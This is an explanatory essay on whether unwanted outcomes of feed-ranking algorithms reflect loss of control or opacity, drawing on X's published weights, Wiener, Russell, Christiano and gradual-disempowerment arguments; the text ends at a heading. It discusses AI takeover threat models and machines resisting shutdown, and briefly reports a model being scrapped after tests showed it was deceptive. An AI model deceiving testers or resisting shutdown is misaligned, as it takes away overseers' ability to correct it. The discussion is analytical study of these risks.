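# When algorithms act beyond their designers' intent: loss of control or opacity?

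## How ranking systems work, and what intent, opacity and control mean

A ranking system is software that predicts how people will respond to items, such as posts or videos, and orders them by a score built from those predictions. Large social feeds work this way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the wider term "recommender systems" for algorithms that select, filter and personalise content, including those used by news aggregators, streaming services and online shops.

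Such a feed can run exactly as coded and still produce results its makers dislike. In January 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published code from its "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that "we know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported research showing that the algorithm favours ragebait, meaning posts made to provoke anger. The scoring weights X has published reward replies, shares, follows and other on-screen actions, and contain no entry for anger.

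People disagree about what has gone wrong in a case like this. Some call it a loss of control, because the designers are failing to get the behaviour they want from their software. Some call it opacity, because they think the software is under control but people outside the firm, and perhaps inside it, cannot see how it produces the result. Others answer that the firm chose the result, or noticed it and allowed it to continue. People have the same argument about search engines, chatbots that companies tune on user approval, and software that sets prices. Much of the disagreement arises because the parties use the words intent, opacity and control in different senses. Those senses are hard to define without knowing what a feed does between the moment someone opens the app and the moment the first post appears.

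### From millions of items to one screen

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members, ranks its feed in stages. Instagram and X use much the same stages.

The system starts by gathering candidates. It has a few hundred milliseconds, far too little time to run a computationally demanding model on everything on the platform, so faster searches pull a shortlist from several sources. LinkedIn's ranker typically scores 512 posts per request. On the short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025), the shortlist is 120 videos out of tens of millions, and the viewer sees six. A post that misses the shortlist gets no score, and later stages cannot add it back.

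Next, a model predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate post. LinkedIn's predictions cover liking, commenting, sharing and "long dwell", or staying on a post beyond a set time. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code. The models learn to make these predictions from data, so nobody at LinkedIn writes a rule that accountants like posts about tax. LinkedIn's model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Its input is a history of up to 1,000 posts the member has seen and what the member did about each one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the record. Engineers now design fewer of the inputs themselves. LinkedIn's new model has about 80% fewer input features than the one it replaced, and X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single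 hand-engineered feature", as the trade site PPC Land reported.

That phrase is easy to misread, because people still decide a great deal in the stage that follows. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

Here c is a candidate post, each p is the predicted probability of one response (or sometimes a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing), and each w is the weight on that response. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built parts of Instagram's feed at its parent company, Meta, call this sum the value model in *Baseline and Incremental*. They point out that it is a formula rather than something learned. The deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms together, but the weighted sum is its core.

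Firms set their weights in different ways. At X, they are constants in a configuration file. At Instagram, engineers choose a few headline metrics, and an automatic search runs live experiments to find the weights that do best on those metrics. So perhaps no one at Instagram ever decided how much a comment should count relative to a like.

X has published the weights its ranking system gives to the actions a viewer might take. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists those from the August release: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of times others have already taken it. Readers were therefore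 mistaken when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly affect the score.

More hand-written rules apply after the sum, before the viewer sees the feed. X's code cuts the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% and that of the third to 43.75%. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. LinkedIn applies what its engineers call business logic to the ranked list.

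The platform logs what the viewer does next. This recorded behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, is usually called engagement. The log becomes training data, which LinkedIn uses to update its ranking models every day. Because the log covers only posts that the system showed to someone, the data is partly a product of the ranker itself. Chen and colleagues make the same point about an item's popularity rate, and give it as a reason not to treat that rate as a measure of cause and effect. A cycle in which a system's outputs change the behaviour it later learns from is called a feedback loop.

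### A feed with two posts

An invented example shows how much can hang on one weight. Take a feed with only two predictions and this score:

score = p(like) + w × p(reply)

Post A helpfully explains how to fix a common washing machine fault, while Post B is provoking because it insults people who call a repairman. The model makes these predictions for a certain viewer.

| | p(like) | p(reply) | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 10 |
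|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (helpful) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B (provoking) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The helpful post scores slightly higher at w = 1, but the provoking one scores much higher at w = 10. The order flips where the two scores are equal, 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.05w, which gives w = 1.5. The change in order comes entirely from w. The model is the same at both settings, its predictions may be perfectly accurate in both, and it has no concept of provocation.

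The value of 10 is realistic, since it is the ratio between X's August weights for a reply and a like. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other, which raises the ratio to 40. In 2023 the ratio was higher still for all posts. CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, passed on a reading of Twitter's documentation at the time in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, a ratio of 54.

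A real formula has more terms, and some of them can lower a provoking post's score. Under X's August weights, A scores 0.10 and B, the provoking post, scores 0.27. Suppose the viewer might report B but would never report A. If the chance of a report is a thousandth of the chance of a like, the penalty is about 0.01 and B stays well ahead. A overtakes B only when the predicted chance of a report passes roughly 7 in 10,000. Whether the provoking post ranks first can therefore depend on how well the model estimates the chance of a report, which is very rare.

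Platforms tend to change their ranking weights often, as Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute noted after the 2023 release. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an analyst who follows X's code releases, puts the like weight in December 2026 at 0.708 and reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72. If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, a reply now counts about seven times as much as a like, so post B still ranks first.

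### What people mean by intent

Suppose the team behind the two-post feed sets w = 10 and viewers get a feed full of quarrels. Whether the team intended the quarrels depends on what "intended" means.

Intent can refer to the objective that the designers wrote down. In the example, this is the score with w = 10, and at a firm like Meta it also includes the metrics that the search uses to tune the weights. In this sense, the feed does exactly what its designers intended, since it sorts by the score they gave it. Such an objective is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what the designers want. A body of theory deals with the ways such a target can be flawed.

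More often, people mean the result the designers hoped for, and this is the sense of "designers' intent". If the team raised w because replies looked like a sign of good conversation, then quarrels are contrary to its intent, even though the formula rewards them. This kind of intent does not appear in the code, so anyone trying to establish it has to read memos and launch reviews or ask the people involved, who may disagree. Users have hopes for the feed too. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making AI systems carry out the intentions of both designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case.

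Designers also foresee and accept some side effects. In a small and harmless example from Instagram, Chen and colleagues describe a new term in the ranking formula that favours posts on which the viewer is likely to tap "See more" to request similar posts. In testing, the term produced a 0.63% rise in a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and a 0.118% fall in time spent in the feed. Meta released the change knowing that it had reduced time spent in testing, although that was not its aim.

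The team may have accepted the quarrels or failed to foresee them. If it ran a test, saw the replies turn hostile and kept w = 10 anyway, it accepted them. If it counted replies and never looked at their tone, it did not foresee the quarrels, though one may still ask whether it should have. The code and the feed are the same in both cases, which differ only in what people at the firm knew when they decided.

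### Opaque to whom, and about what

A system is opaque to people or organizations if they cannot know how or why it produces its outputs or effects. The term "opacity" means little unless a writer specifies which people or organizations are meant and what they cannot know.

Users and outside researchers often can't understand a ranking system because the firm withholds information. When X released much more of its code in August 2026, it said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that users should be able to check whether it is holding their posts back, how fairly the feed treats them and why they see a given post. A single release may not answer all three questions. The weights show how X combines its predictions, but explaining why one viewer got a particular post would also require the model's predictions for that viewer, and judging fairness would require data on whose posts reach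 whom. Researchers cited by Engadget early in 2026 said the code published by then was not the kind of transparency that would help anyone trying to understand X. Part of that complaint is out of date, because X has added the working weights and the code it uses to train its model, but outsiders still need the data on predictions and reach.

Ranking systems can also be opaque to their designers, though in different ways. Instagram's engineers know every term of their formula, but they still test each change on live users because a term's effect depends on all the other terms and on how people respond, which replaying old logs cannot measure. Even a test may not show why a change succeeds or fails. Adjusting three of their signals, including likes, never produced a stable gain, and Chen and colleagues say they hold their explanation for this "without direct evidence". LinkedIn's engineers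 had a more basic gap in their knowledge, since for a while they did not know what their own feed was computing. Hertel and colleagues found numerous bugs in the live system when they compared its scores with scores they computed offline for the same sessions.

Designers can learn some of this with effort. For example, a live experiment measures the average effect of a change, at least on the metrics they thought to record and during the weeks it ran.

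### Control over what

Control is the ability to make a system's behaviour match one's aims and to keep it matching as circumstances change. Loss of control is the lack or failure of that ability, and official definitions differ on how severe and lasting the failure must be. As with opacity, it matters who has or lacks control, and over what.

Control over a single output is the easiest kind to picture. An engineer can take post B down or attach a label that changes its score. X has built labels for posts that fish for replies, and it says a post with such a label gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule is active. In the two-post feed, the label would cut B's score to 0.04, and A would rank above B at any positive w. A similar post without the label would keep its place.

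Control over the overall pattern means deciding, for example, what share of the feed consists of quarrels. The obvious way to do this is to adjust the weights in the ranking formula. At Instagram, engineers can add a new term to the formula within hours and remove it just as fast. But a term's effect can fade as engineers change other parts of the formula. One term that Chen and colleagues studied raised the number of visits by 0.066% when it launched. Eight weeks later, after further tuning of the rest of the formula, that gain was no longer detectable, although the term still increased viewing time.

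Users have a claim to some control of their own. Stray and colleagues take this to mean that people can choose what they see and how far the system personalises it, and can understand the processes behind it. They warn that feeling in control is different from having control. Settings that do nothing can leave users more satisfied, and users may not notice large effects from settings that work.

Finally, someone decides whether to run the system at all. A firm can replace a ranked feed with a chronological one, or shut the feed down. It can have full power to do this even if its engineers have spent a year trying and failing to reduce quarrels among users. A user has no share in this decision beyond the choice to leave, even after mastering every setting in the app.

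## The view that unintended outcomes are a loss of control

The case for calling these outcomes a loss of control predates the internet. Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out most of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. Later writers have applied it to social media and then to whole economies. All of them have to answer the objection that a firm can simply switch its software off.

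### Unforeseen moves and late understanding

Wiener rejected the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that a machine's makers can step in at any time and change what it is doing. Wiener's main example against the idea was a machine that learns to play checkers (draughts).

Wiener wrote that checkers programs that learn "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer picks the weights, and they stay fixed. A learning program stops from time to time, works out from the record of past games which weights would have fitted the wins best, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of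 this, such machines were clearly better players than their programmers, and that both their tactics and their weights could come as a surprise.

A modern feed's weighted sum is much like this, but its quantities are now also learned predictions, so programmers determine less of the result by hand than they did in 1960.

Still, losing at checkers to your own program does little harm, and it may not even be a loss of control, since the programmer wanted the program to win. Wiener's more serious claims are about time. He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine eventually, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

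Wiener also thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough, because the person who has it must know when to use it. He compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles and motor nerves but gets no signal about where the limbs are or whether the body is about to fall, and so cannot stand up. Ataxia, he wrote, can be "quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis". Control theorists have since made this idea exact. An engineering team without such feedback could change any weight in its formula within hours but would not know which one to change.

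Wiener's bottle factory shows what this might look like in business. An owner programs a factory for maximum output, and it runs as programmed. By the time he finds out that production should have stopped six months earlier, unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. The off switch worked the whole time, but he didn't know he needed to use it. He had also set the wrong target, since he wanted profit rather than maximum output. A team that counts replies without reading them is in much the same position.

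Wiener gave a grimmer example of a wrong target, a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

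### Does anything come out that nobody put in?

Four months later, *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the best-known checkers program. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Samuel argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what has been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote. To think otherwise, he said, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

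Wiener had invited some of this by comparing the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master, since a slave certainly has a will. Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Awkwardly for Samuel's side, the 1981 note also records that Wiener was calm about computers in 1952 and said their only danger was that they would embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". This is close to what Samuel argued in 1960. Samuel explained that Wiener's calm had rested partly on a mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited.

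The two men were mostly answering different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's is about whether anyone can foresee it in time. Both can be right. In a long multiplication, for example, the numbers you start with completely determine the answer, but you don't know it until you have worked it out.

Samuel's argument about will still holds up well. X's ranking system has no wish for quarrels, and we can explain why it ranks them first without supposing that it does. His claim about the programmer is harder to defend now. Engineers at LinkedIn specify a neural network and a way of training it, but most of what the network learns comes from the recorded behaviour of members, who did not know they were instructing anything. One can still say that people put in everything that comes out, but it no longer follows that the programmer meant it or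 even knows it is there.

Wiener's argument about speed holds for single posts, since a feed fills a screen in a few hundred milliseconds and no engineer can check each choice first. But the share of quarrels in a feed grows over days or weeks, and firms run experiments that last as long, so people have time to react if they are measuring the right thing. Wiener's comparison to ataxia therefore fits feeds better than his comparison to a speeding car.

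### Social media as a machine with the wrong purpose

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks Wiener's warning has already come true. "It's something that's unfolding now," he said of social media in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021).

Russell's general argument is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person states a goal and the machine works out how to reach it. He explained it again in an October 2026 interview, reported by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests"). He said the method worked in laboratories because the machines could do so little. If a robot can only roll around a building, the person who sends it to the lift can foresee nearly everything that might happen. A machine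 acting in the wider world has many more ways to reach its goal, some of them bad. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

He doubts that designers can solve the problem by writing a better goal, since nobody can list everything people care about and weight each item correctly. Quanta Magazine reports a small example from Dorsa Sadigh, who studies robots at Stanford. She has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street to avoid touching a moving object, such as a plastic bag in the wind.

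Social media algorithms are designed to maximise clicks or time spent. Russell told a World Economic Forum podcast that showing people what they like gets fewer clicks than sending them "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone who will click more readily on whatever comes next. An algorithm can do this without the firm intending it and without any concept of a person, because it represents each user only as a history of clicks. Russell thinks polarisation is an unintended by-product. He expects it to get worse as the software improves, since an algorithm that could model human psychology would be better at changing people.

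Russell said in the same interview that the evidence was suggestive but "not conclusive", because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. He based his claim that algorithms learn to change people on mathematical models. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, has since reported related work by a team that included him.

The algorithm Russell describes also differs from the ones that LinkedIn and X have documented. His algorithm learns a policy that maximises clicks over the long run, so it can learn to change users now in ways that produce more clicks later. A ranker that scores each post by the viewer's likely response today does not take those later clicks into account. It could still drift towards changing users less directly, for instance if engineers keep whichever weights bring people back most often over several weeks. But Russell's mechanism applies in full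 only where some part of the system optimises for the long run.

In 2026 Russell began to use the phrase "loss of control" for something more drastic. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes him on a threshold past which an AI system will achieve its objectives, whatever they are, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". In November Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reported his warning about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A social feed is far from that threshold, since its owner can still change or remove it. In both uses of the phrase, Russell describes a machine pursuing a goal that its makers got wrong, but people have far less say once the threshold is passed.

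### A slow version, with many machines

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, connected unintended outcomes to loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his story, people become much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't, and no machine suddenly seizes power, at least in the first half.

Christiano gives the example of getting a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, which someone can do by trying a hundred messages and keeping those that work. Trial and error cannot be used to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so Christiano expects it to favour goals with quick, measurable results. Police forces would reduce the number of reported crimes, at first by preventing crime and later by making it harder to report. Companies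 seeking higher profits would similarly go from serving customers to manipulating them.

In Christiano's account, people notice the problems, improve the targets and add special rules, and for a while this works. X's label for posts written to attract replies is a small example. Eventually, he argues, the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so they leave the repairs to trial and error too, with another measurable target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers will reasonably disagree about whether the machines' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

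*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the main assumption behind Christiano's story, that the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions. Companies and governments pursued crude metrics long before they had neural networks, and if machine learning adds little to that habit, his story is much less convincing.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, raised a different objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*, arguing that the slow middle period would not last. In his view, if people have AI that is fairly well aligned with their aims, they will use it to build better AI and to undo things like click-driven manipulation on Facebook. If they have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano had granted part of this earlier in the exchange, writing that in his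 median case people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the slow period might look brief from outside. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano was still worried in November 2026, when he used the Hinton Lectures in Toronto to warn about alignment and the shrinking time left for safety work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from machines to institutions. It argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need them. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable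 to them. If AI does the work that people do now, the paper argues, every state could become somewhat like these oil states.

In this account, society as a whole may drift away from what people want even if each AI system does what its owner asked. This could happen because each firm or government gains by replacing people and falls behind if it refuses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how it could happen inside a single institution, where managers cut human deliberation because it looks like an expensive delay once software makes decisions quickly.

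People can hand over a decision without losing control of it, as they do every day when they rely on doctors and accountants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as harmless in itself but disempowering when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements or actions that are not really their own. For now, feeds are a small part of the account Kulveit and colleagues give. They list product recommendation among the choices people have already delegated to software, but add that people still make most economic decisions themselves. Their case about the future rests on incentives and historical comparison, and nobody has yet observed the whole process they describe.

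### The argument in steps

Applied to a ranking system, the view comes down to six premises. The marks show which ones people dispute.

1. Designers give the system a measurable target that differs from what they want.
2. The system learns ways of reaching the target that they did not foresee.
3. As it gets better at reaching the target, the results move further from what they want. (Disputed)
4. They find out too late, or never learn enough to know what to change. (Disputed)
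5. Once they do know, they cannot put it right at a price they can bear. (Disputed)
6. People who cannot bring a system's behaviour into line with their aims, and keep it there, lack control of it. (Disputed in part)

The argument succeeds if either the fourth or the fifth premise is true, along with the others. Wiener relied mainly on the fourth, while Russell and Christiano use both. Samuel could have accepted the first and even the second, as long as nobody concluded that the machine had a will of its own.

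The third premise is weaker than Russell's remarks suggest. In the two-post feed, a model that predicts replies more accurately will find more posts like the provoking one. But a model that predicts reports more accurately may rank those posts lower, because reports carry a large negative weight at X. Better prediction can therefore improve a feed if the formula includes a term for the harm, so the premise holds best for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

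The sixth premise is close to a definition, and the disagreement is over how strictly to apply it. Every product has some effects its designers didn't want, such as the traffic jams that cars cause, so a single unwelcome side effect is not enough to show loss of control. The premise is reasonable when the mismatch between intent and outcome is large and persists after the designers have tried to fix it.

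Kulveit and colleagues need two more premises to get from one firm's feed to a whole society:

7. Institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
8. AI will go on improving until that dependence is gone. (Disputed)

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, particularly the eighth. It points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes implicitly. The pace of AI research in 2026 makes this assumption easier to believe, but even very capable AI would not by itself show that institutions will stop needing people.

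### Why not switch it off?

Most people question the fifth premise first. X could replace its ranked feed with a chronological one tomorrow, and if it can end the quarrels at any time, it seems odd to say that X has lost control of them.

AI researchers have worried for a long time about machines that resist being turned off. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell and his colleagues studied when a machine would allow this, in a model they call the off-switch game. In the version that Quanta Magazine describes, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks first, Harriet will stop it whenever the value is negative. Supposing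 that every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth

(1/100) × ∫₀⁶⁰ x dx = 18,

which beats 10, so the robot does better by leaving Harriet in charge. This works because the robot is unsure what she wants. A robot that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by asking.

A feed ranker is different. It operates without uncertainty about its target, but it cannot prevent people from switching it off and does not plan to try. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell attributed the resistance to the company, saying that algorithms that earn billions are "in some sense protected" by the business that receives the money. The obstacles to switching off are therefore human, and their strength varies considerably.

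Dependence on a system can make it hard to switch off. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion automated employees. He said people who wanted to go back would by then have no other options, and the system could stop them anyway. An off switch would be nearly useless in such an economy. People don't depend on social feeds to that degree. If Instagram turned off its ranking tonight, they would see posts in chronological order, and most of them would manage.

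Competition is a more realistic obstacle. In Gardels' article, Russell says the heads of AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on although all would prefer that everyone stopped. He says a chief executive who stopped alone would lose the investors and then the job. According to him, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they want to stop but will do so only if the others do. Christiano similarly argues that countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

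This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to feeds. Suppose two platforms each earn 10 from provoking feeds. If one calms its feed alone, it loses users and earns 4 while its rival earns 15. If both calm their feeds, each earns 9. Owners who care only about money are not trapped, because they prefer 10 to 9 and would refuse a deal to calm both feeds. But suppose each owner also values a calmer public at 3, which they get only if both platforms change. Calming both feeds is now worth 12 to each, but each still does better by provoking, whatever the other does. A firm can truthfully say that competition stops it from doing what it wants only in this second case. Russell had statements from AI executives to support his version. Anyone who makes the same excuse for a social media company needs similar evidence about its owners. Nick Couldry, in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is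 Capitalism* (2026), thinks profit-seeking is the real problem behind talk of AI running out of control.

Firms can also exercise more restraint than the dilemma suggests. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* recounts that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. Meta accepted a small loss of time spent in the feed when it launched its "See more" term. These sacrifices were limited, and neither firm gave up its main product, but they show that "we can't afford it" is a claim about an amount, which an outsider could in principle check.

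An option gives limited control if using it would do serious harm. A driver in fast, dense traffic has working brakes but cannot stop dead without causing a crash. He still has some control of the car because he can steer and slow down a little. A firm that could reduce the quarrelling in its feed for 1% of its revenue and declines to is making a choice. If the change would ruin the firm and send its users to a rival with the same kind of feed, the firm controls its own software but has little control over how much quarrelling people see.

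A government could make all the platforms, or all the AI companies, slow down together, just as traffic can slow down safely if everyone brakes at once. Russell reads the executives' statements as a request for governments to do this. One executive told him not to expect government action before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case.

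## The view that they show only opacity

People who hold the opacity view think that most unwanted results of ranking systems resemble the failure of Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner could have stopped production but did not know he needed to. Engineers and managers choose the objective, the training data, the weights and where to use the system, and they can change any of these. But they cannot see the effects clearly, and users and governments see even less.

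The loss-of-control view and the opacity view can agree on every fact about the factory but differ over the remedy. If people have lost control, they may need slower machines, or machines that stay uncertain about what people want. If the problem is only opacity, measurement and disclosure should be enough, because people who see a bad result can then correct it. In the two-post feed, a team that notices the quarrels can return the helpful post to the top by lowering the reply weight from 10 to 1.

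This is a prediction about what happens when people get to see more, and there is now some evidence on it.

### Why people cannot see

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). One is secrecy, which firms use to protect themselves from competitors and from people who would game the system. Another is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even if a firm publishes it. The last is the scale of machine learning. An expert with all the code and data may still fail to follow a model that combines thousands of quantities in ways unlike human reasoning. Burrell's example is a network that reads handwritten digits without breaking them into the bars and loops a person would look for.

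Feeds have all three sources of opacity. Publishing the weights removes some of the secrecy but leaves the other two sources in place, and even specialists misread what firms publish. CSMaP passed on a reading of Twitter's 2023 weights in which a reply was worth 54 likes. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply was actually worth 27 likes. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite the same ratio.

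The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in a way that fits Burrell's third source, although he was writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. X's current weights were opaque to the public until X published them in August 2026, so that opacity was never essential. The calculations inside a large neural network are essentially opaque to everyone, because no person or group could check so many steps.

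This is a demanding standard, since ignorance of a single relevant element makes a process opaque. Humphreys says that which elements are relevant varies with the kind of process. He notes a long-standing dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to trust its display. So a process can be opaque by his definition without anyone having lost control of it. Humphreys still drew a strong conclusion about science, writing that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

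### Scientists who keep control of opaque models

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Emanuele Ratti argues that Humphreys overstated this. Ratti uses "control" to mean that a method responds to scientists' standards and that some scientists can follow how it works. He adapts these two conditions from the literature on meaningful human control.

He argues that opacity hinders some goals but not others. In cancer genomics, researchers who want to explain how a cancer works must match the parts of a model to biological entities and processes and work out how these are connected. Large models make this impossible. Other researchers only want to sort tumours into types, and they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measures without looking inside it. The same kind of model can therefore be out of control for one purpose but not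 for another.

Ratti also points out that the model's inner workings are only one part of a longer process. Scientists use judgement when they define the problem, collect and clean the data, decide how to measure success and choose where to use the result. For example, the builders of a tumour detector must decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer, and their decision changes which model counts as best. They may also have to choose between clean data and data that represents everyone, because records from poorly served areas tend to have gaps.

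Ratti concludes that scientists have "at least partial epistemic control", but he does not think they have full control. Some pretrained models have billions of parameters, and adjusting all of them for every task would take too much memory and time. Scientists may then adjust only a few, and what they count as a well-adapted model comes to depend on what the technique allows.

Much of this applies to ranking, where reducing quarrels is closer to sorting tumours than to explaining cancer. A team that wants fewer quarrels needs a reliable count of them, perhaps from people who rate samples of the feed, and a setting that lowers the count. It does not need to know how its network represents a post.

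But the comparison is weaker in two ways. Laboratory measures exist independently of the model, and classifying a tumour does not change it. A feed's engineers, however, judge their work largely by user behaviour, which the feed itself affects, and authors write differently once they learn what ranks well. Scientists in one field also share many standards, whereas the people who choose a platform's metrics may want something quite different from what its users want. Ratti's argument therefore supports the claim that a firm controls its feed, but not that users or the public do.

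### A political tilt without a known cause

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking to its home timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (*PNAS*, 2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used this group to find out whether ranking gave some politicians more reach than others. The researchers worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

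They compared the 1% with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. According to The Conversation, this meant 11,617,373 people without ranking and 46,470,596 with it. For any set of tweets, the measure of amplification was

amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw any of them ÷ share of the unranked group who did) − 1

A value of 0% means ranking made no difference to reach, and 100% means ranking doubled it. A tweet counted as seen by a user if at least half of it was on screen for half a second.

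The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. Ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Contrary to what many people believed, ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

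When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification, which seems to contradict their result for whole parties. Both results can hold because politicians in the same party may reach the same people. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people without ranking and 200 with it, an amplification of 100%. Without ranking, no two politicians share an audience, so each party reaches 200 people. With ranking, the first party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, so the party's amplification is 0%. The second party's politicians reach 400 different people between them, so its amplification is 100%.

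The experiment had two flaws. Users without ranking still saw posts shared by people who had it, so the measured effects were probably smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

Huszár and colleagues suggested that the tilt might arise because parties use Twitter in different ways, but they left the exact mechanism to further research. Twitter could have removed the tilt by giving everyone a chronological feed, but to remove it while keeping ranking, it needed to know the cause. Changing the weights might help if they were responsible, but might do nothing if the tilt came from how politicians wrote, in which case some people would say that there was nothing to fix. People can therefore see an effect clearly in data from millions of users and still not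 know which part of the system to change.

### Letting outsiders look

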